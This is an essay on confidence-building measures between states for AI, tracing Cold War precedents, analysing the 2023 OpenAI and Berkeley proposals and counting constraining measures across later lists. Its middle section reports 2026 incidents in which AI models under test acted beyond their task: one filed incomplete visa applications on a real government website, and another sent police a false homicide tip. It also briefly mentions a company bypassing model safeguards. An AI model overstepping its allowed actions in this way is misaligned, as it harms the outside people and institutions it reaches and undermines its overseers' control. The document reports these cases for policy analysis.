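# Frontier AI companies as authors of and parties to confidence-building measures between states

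## What are confidence-building measures, and why would a company appear in one?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's conduct more predictable to its rivals without necessarily reducing its capabilities. Hotlines between capitals are the best-known example. Others include advance notice of military exercises and invitations to foreign officers to watch them. The term came into diplomatic use during the Cold War, and governments have since applied the idea to outer space, cyberspace and biological research. Artificial intelligence is a recent addition, and it involves unfamiliar participants, the private companies that build the most capable systems. Employees of those companies helped write the first widely cited list of CBMs for general-purpose AI in 2023. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to form in September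 2026 will depend largely on what such companies know.

CBMs address states' lack of information about each other. A government that sees its neighbour's tanks moving towards the border may be unable to tell an exercise from the start of an attack. If it wrongly assumes an attack and mobilises, the neighbour must then judge whether that mobilisation is a threat. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to states' imperfect information about the capabilities and intentions of both allies and adversaries. They argue that even informal rules help by making behaviour easier to predict.

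Machines make intentions harder to guess. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis weapon system misidentified the plane as a military aircraft. By some accounts, the ship's commander was also unnecessarily aggressive. Shoker and colleagues use the case to show how hard it can be to separate a human decision from a machine's error, even with an inquiry afterwards.

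*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces modern CBMs to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. (The 2023 proceedings have the same main title.) In 1972 the two powers signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted some military activities in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 35 states that included members of both Cold War blocs and neutral countries, produced the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The act contained what historians call the first generation of European CBMs. The CSCE agreed on stronger versions in Stockholm in 1986 and Vienna in 1990.

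### Four categories, and the UN's five

Shoker and colleagues sort CBMs under four headings, which they draw from a list kept by the UN's disarmament office. Communication and coordination includes the 1963 US–Soviet hotline, originally a pair of telegraph links, which the two governments used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Observation and verification includes the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly observation aircraft to collect data on one another's military activities. Cooperation and integration covers joint work by rivals, such as clearing landmines along a shared border. Transparency includes the reports on military spending that states have been able to file with the UN since 1981. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that many measures fit under more than one heading.

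Shoker and colleagues' 2023 headings do not quite match their source, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures*, which has five. Three are the same, though the UN list puts exchanges of information mostly under communication, while Shoker and colleagues put them under transparency. The other two UN headings are training and education, and military constraint. Shoker and colleagues evidently knew the training heading, since they remark that table-top exercises could also count as a "training and education" CBM. Their scheme has no counterpart to the constraint heading, which covers some of the most substantial things a state can offer a rival: fewer and smaller exercises, limits on troop movements, heavy weapons kept out of agreed areas, and weapon systems taken off alert.

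The 2023 paper does give a reason for expecting little restraint, which is that states seldom limit the development of their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. That is a reasonable forecast about governments, but a reader who knew CBMs only through the four headings would not learn that they have included limits on conduct for decades.

### Measures that inform and measures that constrain

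Under a transparency measure, a party gives others information but remains free to act as before, while a constraining measure limits what it may do. The two can overlap, because a promise to announce troop movements is also a promise not to make unannounced ones. Puscas therefore counts a measure as constraining only where restraint is explicit in its wording. By that test, constraining measures are rarer than transparency measures in multilateral agreements, and states have more often accepted them in bilateral or regional ones.

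Some definitions leave out constraints. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes CBMs as voluntary, non-binding measures that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and distinguishes them from arms control. This definition fits the US–China arrangement Lonergan discusses, which would not restrain either country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. But it is too narrow to cover the measures the Europeans, Americans and Canadians agreed on in 1986.

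At Helsinki the 35 states had promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, which only required them to disclose their plans. At Stockholm they lowered the threshold, lengthened the notice and added constraints. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) lists these in paragraphs 59 to 62, under "Constraining provisions". The table below applies the rules to a land exercise that a government wants to start on 1 June 1989.

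| Troops in the exercise | What the government must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 or more (or at least 300 battle tanks) | Notify all other participating states in writing, 42 days ahead | 20 April 1989 |
| 17,000 or more | Also invite observers from all of them | 20 April 1989 |
| More than 40,000 | List the exercise in its annual calendar, or not hold it | 15 November 1988 |
| More than 75,000 | Report the exercise two calendar years before, or not hold it | 15 November 1987 |

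The last two rules set deadlines by calendar date, so the notice they required varied. An exercise of more than 40,000 troops needed only 47 days' notice if it was held on New Year's Day, but over thirteen months' if it was held at the end of December. Above 75,000 troops, the notice ranged from about thirteen and a half months to twenty-five and a half. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, which prints the text with a short history, simplifies the two rules to one year's and two years' warning.

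Suppose that in January 1989 a government decides to assemble 50,000 troops in June. It has missed the November deadline, and disclosing its plans in the spring won't make an exercise of that size permissible. It can cut the exercise to 40,000 troops and give 42 days' notice, or wait until 1990. Smaller exercises missing from the calendar can still go ahead, although the states agreed that these should be "as few as possible".

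The rule let a government exercise with any number of troops if it planned far enough ahead. But the government gave up large exercises at short notice, the kind best suited to hiding preparations for a surprise attack. Giving these up would have hurt an aggressor much more than a peaceful state. Theorists call such an act a costly signal. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document also limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three calendar years.

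Any signatory that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, on the ground or from the air, and its inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request. The receiving state could not refuse, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The U.S. Department of State dates the breakthrough in the talks to late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it was willing to accept inspection on its territory. Even then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, East and West spent the last three days arguing over the thresholds for giving notice and inviting observers, and NATO settled for higher figures than it had wanted. The package was "politically binding" but not a treaty, so a CBM can evidently constrain states without being law.

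### Who knows what a frontier model can do?

The governments that signed at Stockholm commanded the troops they were making promises about. A defence ministry could count its own tanks and knew its own plans, so it had information to give a rival, whether or not it told the truth.

A government may not know what the frontier AI models built in its own country can do. A frontier AI company is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The firm holds the model and most of the evidence about its abilities, which are not obvious even to the people who trained it. Much of that evidence comes from red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for dangerous abilities or failures. Some of it is published in a system card, the developer's account of a model's uses, limits and test results. Outsiders often have trouble checking a system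 card because the developer may not give them access to the version of the model it describes. Participants in the 2023 workshop recognized that this creates a problem for diplomacy. Shoker and colleagues write that policymakers will struggle to reassure their counterparts abroad if they are unaware of the capabilities inside their own borders.

Incidents raise the same difficulty more sharply. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had left a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there during May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic reported the incident to the government, so the account of what had happened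 on a government website came from the company.

A second case from the same disclosures shows that the company may not know either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before it had noticed anything. Earlier that summer, the company had found other incidents by reviewing its own test records, as it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity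 evaluations* (2026).

If the false submission had gone to a foreign ministry's website in Beijing instead of the Philadelphia police, Washington would have had nothing to report through an incident channel until someone at Anthropic read the right log and decided to call. Governments don't depend entirely on companies for this information. A government knows something about the AI its own forces use, its intelligence agencies may learn more, and the victim of an incident sometimes notices first. But none of these gives a government what a notifying state had at Stockholm, which was direct knowledge of its own side's activity before anyone else asked.

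### Author, source, party

A company can appear in a CBM in three roles, and arguments about whether it belongs there often run them together.

A company can write a proposal for confidence-building measures. OpenAI co-hosted the workshop behind the 2023 proceedings, and its staff helped write them. Writing a proposal influences which measures governments consider but does not oblige the company to carry them out.

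A company can be a source of information for a government, as Anthropic was over the visa forms. The state remains the party to the measure and decides what to pass on, while the company decides what to tell the state, subject to whatever the law requires. The information can also come from a company other than the one whose model is at issue. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on one of them. After the October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, which would bring a voluntary practice closer to an obligation.

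A company can also be a direct party to an exchange, giving information to another developer or to a foreign body with no government in between. Shoker and colleagues include non-governmental measures in their definition of CBMs, and they suggest that some sharing of incidents could be as simple as an informal meeting between AI labs. The CBMs that Puscas collects include a partial precedent from space, a 2013 recommendation by a UN expert group that private spacecraft operators, as well as governments, be warned of possible collisions in orbit. But warning operators about a shared physical hazard is much less sensitive than telling a competitor how one's own product failed.

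All three roles are easiest to picture with transparency measures. A constraining measure is harder to offer, because the state would be making a promise about a company's conduct. At Stockholm, a government that agreed to forgo a large exercise could order its army not to hold one. To offer a rival state restraint in AI development, a government needs either the company's consent or the legal power to act without it. In the June 2026 episode, according to the official who spoke to Axios, the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, failed, and then turned to export controls.

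## What did the 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley list propose, and who wrote it?

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held the workshop that led to the proceedings. They published the text on 1 August. Earlier proposals for AI confidence-building measures had mostly dealt with AI in weapons and other military systems. The workshop dealt with foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that September, Shoker and colleagues said they hoped to draw attention to risks from the broad adoption of AI in both civilian and military life.

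### The hosts and the authors

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which hosted the workshop for the company. The team studied how artificial general intelligence might affect international security and global stability, according to her Lawfare contributor profile, *Sarah Shoker*. The team's partner was the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, launched in 2022 by Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher who studies emerging military technologies.

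The *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024), published by the lab's parent body, the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, describes the lab's work and gives the date of the workshop. The lab studies, among other things, the politics of the Chinese military, and it runs simulated crises for American military and security officials. Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, heads the institute, which signed a research agreement with the FBI in April 2023. Ritwik Gupta, one of the Berkeley authors, was by September 2023 also a deputy director at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The university co-host thus worked closely with American security agencies, although it did not sell AI. A reader in Beijing might care about those ties at least as much as about OpenAI's role.

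Workshop participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They heard presentations and split into breakout groups to design measures. Shoker and colleagues name 23 authors but add that some participants chose to remain anonymous. They also state that the paper's claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, so OpenAI did not commit itself to anything in the paper, although it hosted the workshop, employed the lead author and put the paper on its website.

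| Organisation | What it is | Named authors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier AI company | 5 |
| Anthropic | Frontier AI company | 2 |
| Hugging Face | Company that hosts openly shared models | 2 |
| Microsoft | Software company and major investor in OpenAI | 1 |
| University of California, Berkeley (including the lab) | University | 7 |
| Center for a New American Security | US think tank | 2 |
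| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Research centre at Georgetown University | 2 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | US think tank | 1 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | UK research centre | 1 |

Ten of the 23 authors worked for companies, and Berkeley had more authors than OpenAI. No named author came from Google, and none came from a Chinese company, university or ministry, although the paper treats China as one of the main states that would have to join.

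The report lists its first two authors, Shoker and Reddie, in order of contribution and the other 21 alphabetically. People could qualify as authors just by sharing ideas at the workshop or giving editorial feedback, so a head count is a poor guide to who did the work, and some of the 21 may have written nothing. Shoker and Reddie are both credited with research, organising the workshop and setting the paper's direction, but only Shoker's note on OpenAI's web page for the report mentions writing. Shoker, who contributed most, was an OpenAI employee, though she shared control of the direction with Reddie, an academic. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology announced the report on its website, it described the work as led by OpenAI and the Berkeley lab.

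The paper attributes ideas to "participants" or to unnamed groups, so readers cannot tell whether a given measure came from a company, a professor or an official, or whether any participant argued against it.

### Hotlines and incident sharing

The proposed hotline would link governments, as existing military hotlines do. After an AI-related clash, a government could use it to explain whether a person or a machine had caused the incident. It could also use the line beforehand to make clear which acts it would not tolerate. Shoker and colleagues give companies no task with the hotline, although the Georgetown centre describes all six measures as ones that AI labs could apply.

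The weakness of hotlines was evident in February 2023, the month of the workshop, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and China's military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite explanations from researchers quoted in the *Christian Science Monitor*. One was that the Chinese military thinks such measures put it at a disadvantage and give the United States licence to act more boldly. Another was that American officers are trained to avoid escalation, whereas a Chinese officer's first concern is to avoid blame for a mistake. This evidence about Chinese thinking is second-hand, and a Chinese co-author might have improved on it. Shoker and colleagues add that a third major power could have reasons to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

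The 2023 paper concludes that a hotline may work only if both sides already agree on how dangerous foundation models are. Other measures on the list, such as joint testing and incident sharing, are meant to supply the data for that agreement. Companies would do much of that work, so they would have an indirect role even in the hotline, the only measure that belongs wholly to states.

Incident sharing is largely the companies' job. They would tell one another when a model failed, when someone exploited it or when they found a vulnerability. In April 2023, two public databases of AI incidents existed, but they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations, which are unlikely to capture failures that companies keep to themselves. Participants suggested a similar database for cases in which a foundation model had endangered international security. It might focus on rare weaknesses and unexpected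 behaviour.

Shoker and colleagues admit that they have not settled what counts as an incident. They tentatively separate the discovery of a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse of a model, such as a disinformation campaign. If a developer's tests showed that its next model was much better than the last at planning the synthesis of a toxin, that would be an incident of the first type, even if nobody had been hurt and nothing had malfunctioned. Reporting it would also tell competitors how capable the unreleased model is.

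The authors also leave open why a company would join and how the others could be sure it was reporting accurately while protecting its intellectual property and its users' privacy. Other industries handle such problems with anonymised data, confidentiality agreements and trusted third parties. Besides informal meetings between labs, participants imagined an international body modelled on the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. It would need money and enough staff to check the information it received.

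### System cards and watermarks

A company that publishes a system card gives up some secrecy, but outsiders learn about the model's abilities without getting access to the model or to the research details they would need to copy it. Shoker and colleagues want the cards for defence systems to cover human operators as well, including the risk that they trust the machine too much. They cite a 2021 UN report that described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat. The description was controversial because outsiders could not easily establish how much the drone had done by itself. A card explaining how the drone and its operators were meant to work together would have helped them begin to find out.

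The authors admit that policymakers seldom read the cards, many of which in 2023 were written for programmers and posted on websites for them. A more serious weakness is that the cards are hard to verify. A card often describes the base model, the version that comes out of initial training, but the public usually gets a version with further training, which tends to make it safer. If the public version refuses to answer an outsider's dangerous question, the refusal neither confirms nor refutes the card's description of the base model. Verification is even harder between rival states, since a state may want to exaggerate its model's abilities to impress an adversary or understate them to avoid alarm. The authors therefore say that joint red teaming should back up the cards.

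The paper also makes a proposal that is not on its list of six. Instead of describing its models, a state could publish how it tests and approves AI systems. If that revealed too much, it could name the officials responsible for approving worrying capabilities, or only define which capabilities need extra approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already does some of this. The proposal should have been a seventh item on the list, because it asks governments to explain their own conduct, which they can do without waiting for a company.

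Watermarks and provenance records deal with a different kind of misunderstanding, the kind that fakes can cause, such as the March 2022 video of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A provenance record is cryptographically bound to a file and shows where the file came from and how it was edited. If a government attached these records to all its genuine videos, viewers could treat any video attributed to it without one as suspect. A watermark is part of the content itself. For text, the developer makes the model produce certain unlikely sequences of words that a detector can later recognise.

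Companies would build these marks into their products and agree on standards, as an industry coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Sony and the BBC was already doing. States can commit, even unilaterally, to using the tools in their diplomacy and security work. This comes closer to a constraining measure than anything else on the list, since a government that promised to mark all its AI-generated material would be giving up its covert use. Shoker and colleagues do not spell out such a promise.

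They acknowledge the tools' defects. Someone can strip a text watermark by paraphrasing, and ordinary JPEG compression removes some image watermarks. A forger can also add a watermark to authentic content, which might make a real ceasefire order look fake. Small developers may lack the money to adopt the tools, and developers of any size may fear that marked images will put customers off. States often value a technology because it is hard to trace.

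### Joint tests and shared datasets

For collaborative red teaming, companies supply the models and often the testers, while governments or international bodies can host. One example was a public test of models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, planned for the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. Shoker and colleagues also point to Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. They note that red teaming a foundation model has an advantage over cyber exercises because it often means finding out what the model can do, which takes little background in machine learning. Diplomats and officials could therefore take part and learn about the risks first-hand.

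The passage on red teaming has hardly any caveats. The closest is a general remark that even simulations can be hard to organise where trust is low. The passage needs more, because both of its examples are poor guides to testing between rivals. DEF CON was an American event for mostly American companies, and Locked Shields is largely an exercise among allies. A company that invited Chinese testers to look for weapons knowledge in its best model would face objections that did not arise at either event.

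The list puts table-top exercises under the same heading as red teaming, but they don't require a model. Participants talk through an invented crisis and learn how the other side would handle it. Shoker and colleagues think competitors could use them in track-two dialogues, the unofficial talks between experts from rival states. They say little about what companies would do there, but presumably a company would contribute people who know how the systems behave.

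The last measure is sharing datasets and evaluations, which the authors describe almost entirely as work between AI labs. Their main example concerns refusals, when a model declines to give an answer that could do harm. For example, a lab with several hundred questions about nerve agents that a safe model should refuse could give them to a competitor. The competitor would put the questions to its own model, count the refusals and see which questions the model wrongly answered. If several labs used the same set, they would have a common benchmark, and small labs would get tests they could not afford to commission.

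American arms-export rules restrict what anyone may tell foreigners about certain technologies, including some with civilian uses. Many labs avoided this problem by testing only with information that the rules did not control. The datasets that Shoker and colleagues recommend sharing would likewise contain public facts, though sometimes ones that are hard to find. Refusal training is also limited to dangerous knowledge that somebody has already identified. If models began to discover new biochemical compounds, a refusal dataset would not cover them, and sharing such data would become riskier. Shoker and colleagues therefore argue for starting early, while the stakes are comparatively low.

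In their September summary, Shoker and colleagues conceded that none of the six measures yet had a route to adoption. Each needed a timetable, a division of labour between the public and private sectors, and named people with authority to keep it running. The proceedings had called for implementation by "AI labs or by relevant government actors", and for most of the measures the choice between the two was still open.

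### Why companies would share safety research

The list relies on companies being willing to share some of their work freely. Shoker and colleagues explain this willingness by treating safety and performance as separate lines of research. Being able to provide information about nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give the details of building a bomb is a safety measure. Developers can improve a model's capabilities without much change in its safety, so they can share their safety work while keeping the methods that make their models better than a competitor's. The researchers call this an "unintended silver-lining" and say that labs know about it, which is why commercial labs often publish research on evaluations and provenance for anyone to use.

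This explains much about which measures appear on the list. Sharing a refusal dataset or a watermarking standard does almost nothing to help a rival train a stronger model. The same reasoning could appeal to governments, which also want to cooperate without revealing their best technology.

But safety information is not as separate from performance information as the argument requires. The authors themselves say that red teaming foundation models is often a search for capabilities, and that developers frequently learn what a model can do only by testing it for safety. A full red-teaming report, or an incident report about a dangerous new ability, therefore also contains information about performance. The argument applies much better to tools for making models safer than to findings about what a particular model can do, and a foreign government worried about a surprise would want the findings.

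### The limits that are missing

All six measures involve sharing information, opening a line of communication or organising joint work. None would cap the computing power used to build a model, restrict training, or slow the move from one model to the next. A model's refusals restrict what users can get from it without limiting what its developer may build. No measure involves announcing a large training run before it starts, so the list has no equivalent of advance notice, the main device of the Stockholm agreement.

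Shoker and colleagues do mention one kind of restraint in passing, listing delayed release of a model until it had sufficient safeguards among the steps that labs had already taken to deal with safety problems. They could have made this a seventh measure, under which companies would promise one another or their governments to hold a model back until it had passed agreed tests, but they did not.

The authors explain the lack of limits by saying that states seldom accept limits without guarantees from adversaries. But they also stress that most developers of foundation models are not states, and they never ask whether a company might accept a limit that its government would not. More charitably, they may still want limits later, since they say that their list is not exhaustive and that some measures on it are more feasible than others, and they recommend CBMs partly because such measures can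 start small and grow into formal rules.

In 2023 the United States was using export controls to keep advanced chips and chip-making materials from Russia and China. Shoker and colleagues judge that such controls will probably not be enough to prevent misuse of AI. Better algorithms reduce the hardware a user needs, anyone can fine-tune an open model, and many people can use a capable model over the internet without owning advanced chips. Export controls also don't address how a state uses the technology it already has.

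The argument is sound, but it covers only the misuse of models that already exist. Training a frontier model still took many thousands of specialised chips in one place, and the paper does not consider whether governments could use those chips to check a promise about training. It discusses observation and verification in general terms, with examples from arms treaties, but no measure on the list, except perhaps watermarks, would let one side inspect the other's AI development.

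Shoker and colleagues excluded cyber risks for another reason. In a footnote, they say that lawyers, NATO and a UN expert group had already done so much work on conduct in cyberspace that the subject deserved its own forum. This was a defensible way to keep the workshop manageable, but it left out a field that later became central. The incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed its test records in 2026 came from cybersecurity evaluations.

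### Monitoring in exchange for data

Two breakout groups at the workshop independently brought up a stronger idea, an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Shoker and colleagues call the analogy common and potentially problematic, but they report the idea behind it, which is that an international institution would oversee compliance and distribute benefits to participating states and labs. A more modest option was to add offices to existing government agencies, such as the White House's science office and its equivalents abroad.

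Participants sketched a bargain for states that complied with monitoring and verification. Such a state would first gain access to infrastructure for testing and evaluating models, then to data, along with subsidies to help young companies do their own testing. This resembles the exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection and can expect help with civilian nuclear energy.

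Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China, whose participation would matter most, already have plenty of data and would therefore gain the least from the reward. They add that some governments might believe CBMs would put them at a particular disadvantage, and that this belief may make more intrusive monitoring "politically intractable in the near-term". They attribute this obstacle to states' attitudes and don't discuss whether companies would have let inspectors in.

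So the stronger idea appears in the paper's conclusion but not in its list. Company influence could explain the omission, but so could an ordinary judgement that the proposal had no chance in 2023. The text fits both explanations, and there is no record of who said what in the breakout groups, so it is unclear which is right.

### What Shoker wrote after leaving OpenAI

Shoker stayed at OpenAI for almost two years after the proceedings came out. During that time, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) noted with some surprise in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that countries which agreed on little else seemed to be forming a consensus about military AI. Brundage, another of the OpenAI authors, was the first to write about the problem of speaking from inside a company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said of his policy work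 in general that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias. He thought it was critical that the policy debate include more voices independent of industry, and he intended to become one.

Shoker left OpenAI in June 2025, after leading the Geopolitics Team for about three years and then working on two other teams. Her fullest public criticism, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, appeared around the beginning of March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. She wrote that frontier AI companies have no coherent policies on military use. She said their published policies are deliberately vague and change often because that keeps the leadership's options open, and that companies should be much more forthright with the public and their own staff. Colleagues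 at OpenAI had often asked her for feedback on such policies, but she presented the piece as her own opinion and drew only on public reporting.

Shoker's main example was OpenAI. The company prohibited all military use when she arrived in 2021, but in 2024 it replaced the ban with wording she found vague. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's openly released models, and a spokesperson answered that the use would have to comply with the company's policy. Shoker pointed out that the policy was ambiguous. The trial might break it if software that turns a commander's spoken words into digital instructions counts as part of a weapon, but might not if the model is considered on its own. She also criticized Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that the models were not yet reliable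 enough, and she took this to mean that he could drop the objection as they improved.

She did not mention the 2023 list or withdraw anything in it, but her criticism is still relevant to it, particularly to system cards, which are supposed to state a model's intended uses. One of the first things a rival's defence ministry would want to know is whether a model may help select targets or steer drones. If companies keep their answer deliberately vague, a card can be accurate about test scores and still leave the ministry guessing how the other side's armed forces will use the model.

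## Do lists written without company authors ask for more?

If company authors weakened the 2023 list, lists by people who do not work for AI companies should contain more measures that limit what a state or a developer may do. Enough such lists exist for a rough check. The earliest predate the 2023 workshop and deal with military AI. A UN researcher published another in 2024, and several more appeared in 2026 as the United States and China prepared to talk about frontier models.

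### Military AI before ChatGPT

The fullest early list is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and written by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of CNAS. The paper describes 13 measures and the drawbacks of each. Many of them, such as talks between academics, shared research on safety, and public accounts of how a state tests its military AI, resemble those in the 2023 proceedings.

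Three of the 13 would limit what a state may do. States could keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the flight paths of airliners. Nuclear powers could promise that a human will make every launch decision, which would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an enemy has killed the country's leaders. They could also promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that are meant to return to base, though missiles would be exempt.

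Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that some of these measures would require states to give up little. As far as they knew, no nuclear power had an uncrewed launch platform in service, and a state that later wanted one could change its mind. Russia might have had more to give up, since its officers had talked about an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Horowitz and Scharre presume that most states would sign the promise on human control only if they thought it matched their existing procedures. Off-limits areas would be harder to agree on, because clashes are most likely in disputed territory, where a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim.

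None of the 13 measures would slow the development of AI, and the reasons CNAS published for this are unrelated to profit. Horowitz and Scharre think armed forces can no more be expected to do without AI than without computers or electricity. A country that cut its military AI programme because it trusted a code of conduct would be vulnerable if a rival cheated. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies would face this risk more often, because democracies are more likely to keep their agreements.

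They also leave arms control, meaning agreements to forgo certain weapons or uses of weapons, to other papers. Counting the limits in CBM lists therefore understates what outsiders want, because a researcher who favours limits may publish them under another heading. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, argues that states could prohibit some military uses of AI if they knew exactly which uses the ban covered and could check on one another.

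The definition of a CBM also affects what a list asks for. The scheme that Horowitz and Scharre adapted from an earlier scholar includes limits on military operations. A few months earlier, *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) had described CBMs as arrangements for sharing information and increasing transparency. A list based on that definition is unlikely to include limits on military operations.

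Horowitz and Kahn (2021) presented the idea to the incoming administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, published on the same day as the CNAS report. They saw a chance to reduce the risk of accidental war while the United States still pursued military leadership. The US Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon social science programme, helped fund the article. Neither sells AI, but a military that wants to lead in AI has its own reason to prefer transparency to limits. The comparison below excludes this article because including it would count Horowitz twice.

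### The UN study

Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), whose test for constraining measures appeared earlier, wrote in an initial framing paper in 2022 that CBMs need not, as a rule, limit how a country develops and adopts AI. But she cited Horowitz and Scharre in giving limits on AI in nuclear operations as an example of what states might agree to, and set out their proposal for an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The UN work therefore drew directly on the CNAS list, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

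Puscas suggests ten measures in her 2024 study, her fullest treatment of the subject. Most would have states publish, discuss or fund something. The two that would set clear limits are an agreement among states not to use AI in particular high-risk settings and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons with red lines on their deployment.

Both limits concern the use of AI, and neither would restrict what developers train. Puscas did not include a limit on training, although her subject was AI in international security generally, not only in weapons, and she was writing more than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

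### Proposals from 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing prompted proposals about frontier models themselves. The day before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in May, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggested that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would have them compare ways of organising red teams. The only limits he recommends are on what the two sides tell each other. For instance, neither should explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, and neither should share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

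Two months later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that each government should use the talks to describe its methods for assessing and reducing risks, not to negotiate. Neither would hold back a model on condition that the other did the same. Red lines and restrictions on releases might come up after trust had grown. They want any global forum that develops from the talks to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". This is less than the participants in the 2023 workshop were prepared to discuss, since some of them had sketched an inspection agency.

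MacCarthy and Schonander argued against people who wanted more. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hoped for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". They also cite Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who thought the governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

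The most ambitious idea is Plan A, a scenario that Kimmel, a former American diplomat, described in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. The United States and China would agree to declare their computing power and to pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and thinks Beijing may see them as a covert way to contain China's rise. He compares China's position on AI to its nuclear build-up, where it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

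### Counting the limits

The table sorts the measures in six documents. Where a document lists its measures, each item counts once. In essays, each separate proposal for the two governments counts once, so those figures are rougher. A measure counts as a limit only if it passes Puscas's test, which requires explicit words of restraint. Measures that could restrain someone, depending on their terms, have their own column.

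| Document | Authors and funding | Risks addressed | Inform, communicate or cooperate | Doubtful | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | 10 of 23 named authors from companies; OpenAI and a Berkeley lab as hosts | Foundation models in international security | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| CNAS, 2021 | Think-tank researcher and professor; grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York | Accidents and escalation with military AI, including nuclear | 8 | 2 | 3 |
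| Puscas, 2024 | UN researcher; nine governments and Microsoft | AI in international security | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Singer, 2026 | Think-tank researcher; technology companies among his programme's funders | Extreme misuse of frontier models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | Commentary for a think tank; Amazon among its donors | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unreliable models | 5 | 0 | 0 |
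| Plan A, as Kimmel describes it, 2026 | Authors outside the companies | Risks from frontier AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |

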